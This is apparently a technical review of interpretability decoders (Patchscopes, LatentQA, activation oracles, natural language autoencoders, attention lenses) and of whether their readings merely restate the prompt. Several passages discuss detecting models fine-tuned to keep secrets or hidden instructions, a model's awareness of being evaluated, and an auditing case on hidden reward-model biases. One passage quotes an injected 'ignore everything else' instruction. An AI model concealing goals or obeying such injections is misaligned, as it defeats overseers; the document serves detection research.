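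By contrast, none of Pythia 12B's six published examples turns into a description of "x", but some repeat the entity's name. At layer 8, the description of George Washington is just "George Washington". At layer 10, the model continues from "Titanic" with "Titanic, Titanic" before describing a passenger liner. The second "Titanic" may be a copy of the first, since the model can attend to words it has already generated. In longer outputs, one copy from the inserted state can therefore lead to others.

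### Is contamination the right explanation?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues offer contamination only as a possible cause of the falling scores and leave measuring it to future work. Their description test can't isolate contamination because they always inserted a state at the same layer it came from. At later layers, more of the placeholder remained in the target run, but the source state had also changed. Later states increasingly encode the next token, which might also make an entity harder to describe.

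Their attribute test did vary the source and target layers separately. They gave GPT-J prompts such as "The largest city in x", replaced the hidden state at "x" with the one at "States" from a sentence about the United States, and checked whether "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. Success was highest when both layers were early or in the middle of the network. It fell at late source layers, which fits the shift toward next-token prediction, and at late target layers, which fits contamination.

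However, a late target layer also leaves the model fewer layers in which to look up the largest city. A researcher could separate these explanations by blocking attention from new positions to the placeholder in the layers below the insertion. If accuracy recovered, the placeholder had caused the errors; otherwise, the model probably had too few layers left for the lookup. A simpler test would be to replace "x" with an ordinary word such as "table", since contaminated outputs should then start to describe furniture.

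The attribute results also depend heavily on scoring. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate than a trained linear classifier on six of twelve tasks, including naming a company's chief executive, where it scored 47.8% against the classifier's 5.0%. But for each source layer, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a success if the answer appeared in the output from at least one target layer, whereas the classifier made only one prediction. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether the model can extract an attribute at all, but it would overcount echoes, because with enough layers and 20 tokens from each, a word from the source or target prompt will sometimes appear by chance.

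Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiment on two-step questions suggests another reason late insertion may fail. For a question such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", they moved the state that should represent Microsoft into the part of the prompt that asks for the CEO. This raised accuracy from 19.57% to 50% on 46 questions, again counting a success if any pair of layers worked. Target layers 6 to 16 were the most effective. They think that, by later layers, the model has already processed the request for a CEO without knowing which company it concerns.

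### Fixed and learned target prompts

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a reading depends on the target prompt. They wanted to know whether a single state in GPT-J encodes several upcoming tokens. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they asked whether the state at "in" already encodes "York" and "City" as well as "New".

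One study inserted hidden states at the last token of four fixed prompts, including "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and "The multi-tokens present here are". It also used a separate learned prompt for each layer, made of ten vectors instead of words. These vectors were trained to make the model's output after the insertion match its later predictions in the original text. For comparison, the study fitted linear maps that predict either the final hidden state or the vocabulary scores directly.

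The table gives each method's best accuracy at any layer, in per cent, measured against GPT-J's own continuation on 1,000 test positions.

| Method | Next token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to the final state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

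For the next token, fixed and learned prompts are equally accurate at their best layers. The learned prompt's best layer is the last one, where the target prompt can barely affect the output. For the second token, the learned prompt is more than twice as accurate as the fixed ones, and its accuracy peaks in the middle of the network. Both kinds of prompt decode the same hidden states, so a fixed prompt's failure to decode a token doesn't mean the information is missing.

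With fixed prompts, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 36.5%, even though tokens further ahead should be harder to predict. This is likely because Pal and colleagues added the correct earlier tokens to the target prompt. When the model had to produce "City", the text after the insertion already contained "New York", which makes "City" much easier to predict even without the inserted state. The linear maps did not have these earlier tokens as input, and their accuracy fell with distance.

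The same help affects the second token. A table of which token most often follows which, built from the Pile, gets 20.1% of second tokens right, almost as many as the fixed prompts. The learned prompt gets 48.4% right, which is much better evidence that the state encodes more than one upcoming token. Running the same prompts without inserting a state would show how much the added tokens contribute. All these figures may be somewhat high for ordinary text, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

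Like the tuned lens, learned prompts can hide the current token because their training rewards later predictions, but they have less freedom to do so. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers have 40,960 trainable values per layer, whereas an affine map between GPT-J's hidden states has about 16.8 million. A learned prompt also can't delete a direction from the state before insertion, because it affects only how the remaining layers process the state, through attention.

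In Pal and colleagues' example, "Marty McFly from", the early-layer readings at "from" continue the prompt with places such as Australia or Boston. From around layer 6, the readings begin to connect the name with a film, and at layer 25 the reading is "Back to the Future". All of these readings continue the prompt rather than repeat "Marty" or "from". A token-identity prompt applied to the same early states should be more likely to return "from". Neither result would be wrong, but only the token-identity reading would count as a current-token echo.

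### Correcting for the target prompt

The most direct way to correct for the tokens the target prompt always favors is to run the prompt without inserting anything and compare. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* does this by measuring how much each token's probability changes from that run. Suppose "hello" has a probability of 25% without the inserted state and 20% with it, while "Green" goes from 0.001% to 2%. "Hello" still ranks higher, but its probability has fallen by a fifth, while that of "Green" has risen 2,000-fold. The comparison correctly keeps echoes of the current token, because those come from the inserted state. It can also exaggerate very rare tokens, whose probabilities may multiply without becoming large.

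An unpatched run still contains an ordinary token at the insertion point, so another useful control inserts a meaningless vector. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) moves states from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model answers the same question directly. It then replaces successful insertions with vectors of the same length that point partly or entirely in a random direction. In a Patchscope, a word that still appears with a fully random vector must come from the target prompt or the model's weights. This control would be especially valuable when the target prompt repeats the question, as it does in that study, because a word from the question could then reach the output regardless of the inserted state.

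*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* combines results from multiple token-identity prompts. This should push an echoed token such as "hello" down the list if it appears in only one prompt, but an arrow that appears in all of them will stay near the top.

The same study multiplies the inserted vector by a number $\lambda$, which a language model chooses for each case. *Superscopes* (2025) likewise amplifies vectors before inserting them. It reports that ordinary Patchscopes rarely succeed on the outputs of feed-forward networks, which are additions to the residual stream, not complete hidden states. Amplification makes a weak vector stand out against what the later layers add. But it also changes which decoder the researcher is using. Most current models normalise the input to every attention and feed-forward block, so the size of their updates stays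 limited however large $\lambda$ becomes. At the patched position, the prediction therefore approaches

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[\lambda h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \tilde F_k\Big]\, W_U \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U ,$$

which is the logit lens. A strongly amplified Patchscope should thus suppress words from the target prompt but bring back any echo that the later layers would have erased. If a researcher, or a language model acting for one, picks the value of $\lambda$ that gives the most meaningful words, the choice may also favour or suppress echoes. A comparison of echo rates needs a fixed $\lambda$ or results for a range of values.

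None of these corrections removes the placeholder's own states from the lower layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest inserting states at several layers or positions at once. If the researcher replaces the placeholder's state at every layer with the source state from the corresponding layer, later tokens can no longer attend to "x", but they can attend to the source token's early states, where its identity is easiest to recover. This would reduce target-prompt echoes but risk adding current-token echoes, and the reading would no longer describe a single layer. Inserting a late state at an early target layer avoids that problem and leaves little of the placeholder, but the model then processes the state through layers it has already passed, which gives those layers more opportunity to add new words.

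## When a decoder describes an activation in sentences, is it restating the prompt?

The description may be restating the prompt even if the two share no words. A decoder that is itself a language model can recover the prompt from a hidden state, then answer using that text and its own general knowledge. Counting matching words won't detect this, and most published benchmarks can't distinguish such an answer from one that draws on what the model under study has computed or learned, though a few newer tests can.

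### How these decoders work

These decoders also insert hidden states into a language model, usually a copy of the model under study, but they differ in whether and how researchers train it.

*SelfIE* (2024) involves no training and works like a Patchscope whose target prompt asks for an interpretation.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's LatentQA fine-tunes the decoder on questions and answers. A proprietary language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. The model under study processes the control prompt. The decoder receives that model's hidden states from one layer, often for a long stretch of tokens, and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Barez and colleagues point out that this training addresses a weakness of Patchscopes, which give a model a kind of input it never received in training.

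Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two more training tasks. One consists of yes/no questions about a text. In the other, the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose states it receives. Their oracles add each hidden state $v$ to the state $h$ of a placeholder, a question mark, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

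The placeholder therefore stays in the sum, but the oracle can learn during training to disregard it.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no questions or answers about activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer turns a hidden state $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor turns $z$ back into a vector. Training minimises the squared error

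$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{Reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2 .$$

### Restating a prompt without repeating it

In an example from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, rewording the question changed whether the decoder copied its answer from the source prompt. The source prompt was the fragment "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". When the target prompt asked for "the official currency", a LatentQA decoder copied "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". When it asked for "the monetary unit", the decoder answered "the New Zealand dollar". The word "dollar" isn't in the source prompt, but anyone who read the fragment could have inferred it. Counting matching words would give the two answers very different scores, although both could come from the prompt alone.

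The decoder's answer can also come from its own prompt. When the question stated a wrong currency as fact, the decoder repeated the error, answering that it was "indeed the Shekel".

Suppose researchers train a model on biographies of an invented person, Thexyx Wyryx, whose favourite food is an invented dish, Braiseroast. If the source prompt is "My name is Thexyx Wyryx", even a perfect reconstruction of it contains only the name. If a decoder that was not trained on the biographies outputs "Braiseroast", the information must have come from the hidden states. A decoder that was trained on them may instead have recovered the name and retrieved the dish from its own weights.

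A hidden state depends only on the source text and the weights of the model that processed it. The study calls information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A test for privileged information has to rule out both the source text and the decoder's own knowledge as the origin of an answer.

### Answering without the activations

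A study by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, first released in 2025 as *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, began with six factual tasks from earlier work on such decoders. Each source text mentions something, such as a country, and the question asks for a related fact, such as its currency. A response counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens.

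The baseline gives an ordinary copy of the model the source text and the question, without any hidden states. A second experiment tests whether the hidden states contain enough information to recover the text. Separate inversion models, trained on 8.8 million web passages, reconstruct a text from its layer-15 states, and an ordinary model then answers the question from the reconstruction.

The table gives accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The LatentQA and Patchscopes figures are averages over source layers 1 to 15.

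| Task (number of examples) | Original text only | LatentQA | Text rebuilt from all states | Patchscopes | Text rebuilt from one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country (128) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Country of a food (36) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
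| Maker of a product (864) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Constellation of a star (176) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

LatentQA and the text-only baseline both average 0.64. On Ministral-8B, a second model, the baseline averages 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The Patchscopes figures are unstable. When the researchers ran the same experiment on Llama sequentially instead of in parallel, Patchscopes' average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

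The inversion models recovered the text almost perfectly from all the states together, with a BLEU score (a measure of word overlap, up to 100) of about 95. When given a single state, they scored between 6 and 13 but often kept the text's structure and topic. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

When both methods use only layer 15, LatentQA scores 0.68 and 0.83 on the two athlete tasks, while answers from the text rebuilt by inversion score 0.58 and 0.76. Li and colleagues' statement that inversion always outperforms the decoders in this setting therefore isn't quite true. They suggest that ordinary models lose points by giving long answers that don't reach the fact within 20 tokens. However, a model fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions to answer from text scored only 0.52 and 0.39 on these tasks, so length probably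 doesn't explain the whole gap.

These results show that the six tasks can't establish whether a decoder conveys privileged information, but they don't show that LatentQA reconstructs the prompt. The decoder and the model under study start from the same weights, so they encode the same facts, and we would expect similar scores even if the decoder read those facts directly from the hidden states.

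Untrained decoders seem to recover much less of the text. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged a document's hidden states in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and inserted the result into a prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the output described the document as empty. When the prompt opened a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the outputs retained a weak trace of the source, but 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition. The paper also reports an unsuccessful attempt to get LatentQA working from its released code and checkpoint, although Li and colleagues managed to retrain it.

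### Facts that the decoder doesn't know

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people with six attributes each. They trained the model under study on about 36,000 synthetic biographies and interviews, but gave the decoder none of them. The source prompt was always "My name is" followed by the person's name.

The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version assigns attributes at random, which makes him French and a skier. The fantasy version uses invented names, countries and foods, as in the Thexyx Wyryx example. The table gives accuracies for the first two versions with Llama-3.1-8B.

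| Attribute | Original: text only | Original: Patchscopes | Original: LatentQA | Shuffled: text only | Shuffled: Patchscopes | Shuffled: LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Music | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
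| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

On the fantasy version, every method scored zero on every attribute.

LatentQA evidently recovered the name from the hidden states and inferred the country from it. When it decoded the model trained on shuffled facts, only 3% of its answers matched the country that model had learned, while 94% matched the original country that fits the name. The original version alone would have suggested that LatentQA decodes the country itself from the hidden states, since it scores twice as high as the baseline there.

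Patchscopes still scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games in the shuffled version, but it gets one attempt per target layer. An ordinary model given the same number of attempts but no hidden states scored 0.19 on both, so most of this success is probably luck.

The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The trained model had learned the facts, completing sentences such as "Thexyx Wyryx is from" with 50 to 92% accuracy. But it may not retrieve a favourite food while processing "My name is Thexyx Wyryx", in which case the hidden states wouldn't contain that food for a decoder to read. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on an extended fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten values per attribute. The classifiers reached 18 to 38% accuracy on people held out from their training, where guessing would give roughly 10% or more, so the states contained at least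 some of the information.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that decoders use information from their own training. When Li and colleagues trained both the decoder and the model under study on the fantasy facts, LatentQA averaged 0.24 over the six attributes. When they trained only the decoder, so that the model under study had no training data about these people, LatentQA averaged 0.27. It should have scored zero if it reported only information from the model under study. Some of its answers may be guesses from the short list of possible values, but the decoder learned those values in training too.

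### Replies from the developers of activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues addressed this objection. Because the original PersonaQA wasn't public, they built their own shuffled version with 100 people. They trained each oracle only on the unmodified model, then applied it to a copy fine-tuned on the biographies, so the oracle couldn't have learned the facts during its own training.

With the full set of training tasks, accuracy was about 14% on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. This is good evidence that some information came from the hidden states, though the oracles were wrong most of the time. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may be partly responsible for the errors, because the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts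 appeared in yes/no questions.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested models with secrets. In one game, a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B-IT gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The source prompts don't contain the word, so reconstructing them wouldn't reveal it. The oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, the oracle identified a hidden instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. This instruction does appear in the prompt, encoded in base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), although Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt. A decoder that recovered the encoded text might decode it, so the secret-word game is a better test of whether the oracle does more than restate the prompt.

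In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a follow-up that Karvonen co-wrote, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) accept that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. They replaced the LatentQA questions with ones based on a model's written reasoning. Another model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The answer should be hard to guess from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its hidden states. These questions raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With other changes added, such as reading several layers at once, the score reached 0.435.

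In one test with a text-only comparison, they asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's state and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B did when answering from the full text. The oracle may have used information that the text doesn't reveal, but it had also been trained to answer questions, which could account for some of the difference. A model with the same training but only the text as input would be a fairer baseline.

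### What the training rewards

Question-answering training rewards a decoder for correct answers, however it reaches them. If the source text determines the answer, as it does for most questions about a control prompt, a decoder that recovers the text can reach the lowest possible loss. The training therefore doesn't favour decoding what the model computed over recovering its input. Bauer and colleagues' questions reduce the incentive to recover the text because the text of the first part shouldn't be enough to answer them.

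Training a decoder to predict earlier tokens directly rewards it for restating the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues exclude the tokens whose states the oracle receives from those it must predict, so it can't succeed by repeating the current token, but it still has to reconstruct nearby text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained decoders to reproduce up to 50 preceding tokens, then fine-tuned them on questions. On one evaluation, the decoders that had seen two or three million sequences in the first stage ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

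The autoencoder's objective also favours restating the input, though less obviously. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the studied model's layers up to the one being read. If the verbalizer quoted the whole source text, the reconstructor could process it much as the original model did and reach nearly the same hidden state. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit explanations to fewer than 500 tokens and train on longer texts, which makes complete quotation impossible. Explanations still sometimes quote whole sentences from the source, and the researchers expect that stronger optimisation could make this more common.

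Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tune both models on descriptions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text alone, listing the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. After this fine-tuning, the explanations already account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the hidden states. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60 to 80%, but the gain could come from more detail about the source text, information about the model's processing, or both.

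### Do the autoencoder's descriptions go beyond the text?

During training, explanations became more informative on five evaluations, such as inferring a user's occupation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five. The evaluations are therefore useful for comparing autoencoders but can't show that the explanations contain more than the prompt does.

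We would also expect these errors from partial reconstruction. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation described a citation of the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source on the subject that the text never mentions. The inversion models similarly replaced one stadium with another.

A description that restates the prompt can still be right about the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 reads a system prompt that rewards even numbers, then usually gives an even number when the user asks for an odd one. The decoder's explanations mention the reward, which is in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in an explanation, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's hidden state. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The mention of the reward therefore seems to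 reflect information the model was using, as well as repeating the prompt, although the behaviour was fragile and didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Their tests of whether a model suspects it is being evaluated vary in how well they rule out restatement. In one, they rewrote evaluation prompts to look more realistic, and the explanations mentioned evaluation less often or equally often. A decoder that recovered the prompt text and assessed its realism itself would produce the same result. The test flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations. Both were about designing evaluations, so restatement probably explains those flags too.

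A better test leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the hidden states. The explanations mentioned evaluation more often when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector associated with being tested, and less often when they subtracted it. This happened even on evaluations where Opus 4.6 never wrote about being tested, so the explanations must have reflected the change in the hidden states, not just the source text.

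The auditing experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The autoencoder's explanations sometimes named this study even when the prompt only asked for something like an omelette recipe, so the name can't have been copied from the prompt. But the autoencoder's verbalizer, which writes the explanations, started as a copy of the same fine-tuned model, so it had also learned about the study and could have supplied the name itself. Applying this verbalizer to hidden states from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show whether it did. If the explanations still named the study, the information would have come from the verbalizer.

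## What do lenses on attention outputs show about copying?

An attention head's output doesn't include the current token's embedding, so decoding it can show that the head has brought a token from elsewhere in the prompt. A related technique lacks this advantage because it multiplies the whole hidden state, which includes that embedding, by the weights of copying heads. The main studies of both techniques didn't count echoes, so the strongest evidence about copying comes from experiments that remove or replace the heads' outputs.

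### What a head adds to the residual stream

A head uses a value matrix $W_V$ to turn each state it attends to into a shorter vector. It averages these vectors by attention weight, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\hat h_j$ is the normalised state there, the head adds

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \hat h_j$$

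to position $i$. The attention weights determine where the head reads, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from there. In Llama-2-7b, a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions but a head's value vector has only 128, so one head can pass on only a small part of a state.

Suppose a model reads "Mr Green called. Please ring Mr", and the embedding of the final "Mr" adds 3 units of "Mr" to the residual stream. At that position, an induction head gives 90% of its attention to "Green" and 10% to the final "Mr", and it copies tokens with a strength of 2. The head writes 1.8 units of "Green" and 0.2 units of "Mr". The residual stream now holds 3.2 units of "Mr" and 1.8 of "Green", so the logit lens returns "Mr", while a lens on the head's output returns "Green".

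Attention weights help identify heads that write the current token back, but they can mislead. An earlier head may have already moved "Green" into the state at "called", and a later head could then copy it from there without attending to the word "Green" itself. Heads also often attend heavily to an unimportant token at the start of the prompt, so Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector before comparing positions.

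### Decoding a head with the model's own unembedding

The simplest attention-output lens applies the logit lens to a single head's output. *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sakarvadia, 2024), does this for head 8 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using the model's shared embedding matrix. This lens isn't trained, so it can't learn to favour the model's final prediction.

Normalising the head's output hides how strongly the head writes, so 0.01 units of "Green" give practically the same reading as 10 units. A head that barely affects the model can give as strong a reading as one that determines the answer. Direct logit attribution can avoid this by dividing the head's output by the number used to normalise the model's full final state. The contributions of all heads, feed-forward networks and the embedding then add up to the final score for "Green", apart from any bias terms.

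The plain unembedding can also miss copying that the model depends on. To find "Green", an induction head relies on an earlier head that has written "the previous token was Mr" into the state at "Green". Because the earlier head copied "Mr" to the next position for another head to read, it may have used directions that barely affect the unembedding's scores.

### One trained map per head

*Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the unembedding with a separate trained matrix for each attention head. The paper tests only GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. Each matrix turns one head's output directly into scores for about 50,000 tokens and has about 38 million parameters. Together the matrices have 5.5 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the model, and training them on a collection of books took roughly 14,000 GPU hours.

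Their training target is the model's final output, so Attention Lens carries the tuned lens's risk of hiding copied tokens that the model doesn't go on to predict. The printed formula may even increase that risk. With $p$ for the model's final distribution and $q$ for the lens's, Belrose and colleagues minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, whereas Sakarvadia and colleagues write the divergence the other way round:

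$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The order in the printed formula heavily penalises a lens for giving probability to a token to which the model sometimes gives almost none. Suppose a head writes the same copy of "Green" every time, but the model's final probability for "Green" is 90% in half the cases and 0.01% in the other half. If "Green" and one other token are the only options, the tuned lens's loss is lowest when the lens gives "Green" 45%. With the printed order, the loss is lowest at the normalised geometric mean, about 3%. A lens whose code follows the printed formula would therefore hide the copy more thoroughly.

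The trained map can return mostly frequent words, as the tuned lens can at early layers. For the prompt "Correct the grammar in this sentence: The apple are red.", the top 50 tokens for head 8 in layer 9 are mostly punctuation and words such as "and" and "of". They include "the", "in", "this" and "The" from the prompt, as well as its colon and full stop, but not "grammar", "apple" or "red". Matches with such common tokens are poor evidence that the head copies from the prompt.

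When Sakarvadia and colleagues added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the same head's top tokens changed to "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich", with "Nazi" in sixth place. The change may reflect copying from the instruction or, as with the tuned lens, anticipation of the output.

They compare the trained maps with the plain unembedding by inspection and find the trained readings richer, leaving quantitative tests to future work. They also suggest that relevance to the model's input would be a better training target. In a study of echoes, that target could introduce the opposite bias, because it might reward a lens for returning prompt words whether or not the head had copied them.

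### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

Feucht and colleagues distinguish token induction heads, which copy the next token literally, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They looked for both kinds in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b by patching the output of one head at a time.

To find concept heads, they wrote a sequence of random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the random tokens and the first piece, "w". In a corrupted version, different tokens replaced the first half, so there was nothing to copy. They took a head's output at the last repeated random token in the clean version and inserted it into the corrupted one. The head's concept copying score is the average change in the probability of the second piece,

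$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big(P(c_2\mid \text{head patched})-P(c_2\mid \text{corrupted})\Big),$$

over 1,024 names. The reasoning is that a head which already raises "ax" before the model has read "w" probably carries the whole word. For the token copying score, random tokens replace the name, and the score measures the change in the probability of the very next token.

The two rankings overlap little, particularly in the Llama models. Concept heads are mostly in early to middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane".

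Single heads have very small effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b scores about ten times as high as the next one but adds only 0.11 percentage points to the probability of the second piece. Removing groups of heads gives better evidence. Feucht and colleagues asked the models to continue lists of ten words with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and replaced the outputs of the top heads with their averages over ordinary text.

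Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. Removing token heads stopped it from copying random tokens, though it could still copy lists of English words by using their meanings. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated. When given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing.

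A prompt word can therefore appear in the output even when the heads that copy literal tokens aren't working. A model can also copy a word's meaning without its tokens, and a search for matching tokens would miss this. When the researchers moved the outputs of Llama-2-7b's top 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model tended to output the Chinese translation of the word from the first prompt.

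The separation is weaker in the other model families. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also harmed the copying of random tokens, and removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b also harmed translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two functions may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other models.

### Two lenses on the same state

The value and output weights of these heads can serve as a lens on any hidden state. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, add up the weights of the top $k$ concept heads, $C_k$:

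$$L_{C_k}=\sum_{(\ell,h)\in C_k} W_O^{(\ell,h)}\,W_V^{(\ell,h)}.$$

Summing over token heads in the same way gives a token lens. Each lens sums 80 heads, and both were tested on Llama-2-7b with word analogies. For capitals, the model was run on phrases such as "She travelled to Athens", and the state at the last token was multiplied by the lens. The test was whether Athens − Greece + China came closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task.

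Accuracy on analogies of this kind was 80% with the concept lens and 47% with the untransformed states. The token lens did better where spelling matters, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses worked for noun plurals, but only the token lens worked for verb endings, as in "search" and "searches". The same state at "searches" therefore yields mainly the word's meaning through the concept lens and more of its written form through the token lens.

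The experiment measures how transformed states relate to each other, not which tokens they decode to. If we decoded the state at "coding" after each transformation, we would expect the token lens to return "coding" more often and the concept lens to return related words. In the analogies that failed, the closest word was often one of the words already in the sum, which may mean that the transformed states keep some information about the specific words.

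Neither lens completely removes the information it is meant to filter out. One head passes on at most 128 dimensions, but 80 heads together could cover 10,240, more than the 4,096 in a hidden state. Both matrices have full rank, so they reweight directions without deleting any. The analogies still worked when Feucht and colleagues kept only the strongest 256 dimensions of each lens, so a stricter filter seems possible.

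Applying the summed weights to a state also changes what an echo means. In a normal run, each head attends to some positions and mostly ignores others. The lens shows what all the chosen heads, including those in layers the model has already passed, would write if each gave its full attention to the state being read. At "Green" in "Mr Green called and left", a token lens would probably return "Green", although no head ever copies the name to a later position. The reading shows that copying heads could retrieve the token from that state, but it would be an echo artifact if taken as evidence that copying took place.

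### From reading words in images to reading objects

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) combined such a sum with the unembedding in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They studied four vision-language models, which convert an image into a sequence of vectors and process these together with text. OCR, or optical character recognition, is the reading of text in images.

They placed random English words over photographs and asked the models to transcribe them. For each head, they decoded its output at the last prompt position with the plain unembedding and recorded the average probability of the written word over 1,024 images. Replacing the top 10% of heads with their average outputs eliminated the models' ability to transcribe, while removing as many random heads from late layers did less damage. The lens sums the weights of this top 10% into a matrix $L_p$ and decodes the result:

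$$\mathrm{VerbalLens}(h)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(L_p\,h).$$

The closest parallel to a prompt echo is an image patch showing the word "PATHWAY", which the lens decodes as "pathway". This is expected because the researchers chose heads whose outputs decode to written words. Other patches are more informative. In Qwen3-VL-8B, forcing the heads to attend to a bird's wing made the model output "feathers", and the lens returned "cloud" for a patch of clouds. The image contained neither word as text.

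Such readings appear from layer 0, where the logit lens returns mostly noise. To measure them, Feucht and colleagues tested whether each lens gave an object's name a higher probability when the image contained that object. VerbalLens distinguished images with the object from images without it at every depth, whereas the logit lens did so mainly in late layers. Summing the weights of all heads gave a weaker effect than summing only those of the selected heads.

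VerbalLens's advantage is much smaller when the lens has to locate the object within the image. The researchers measured the overlap between the patches where a lens assigns the object's name a high probability and the patches the object occupies, with 1 as a perfect match. For Qwen3-VL-8B, VerbalLens scored 0.190, the logit lens 0.161 and a lens from random heads 0.167. On the 2B model, VerbalLens scored 0.463 and the logit lens 0.462 on a related measure that doesn't require a single threshold. The advantage may be smaller for locating objects because these models store general information about an image in arbitrary patches.

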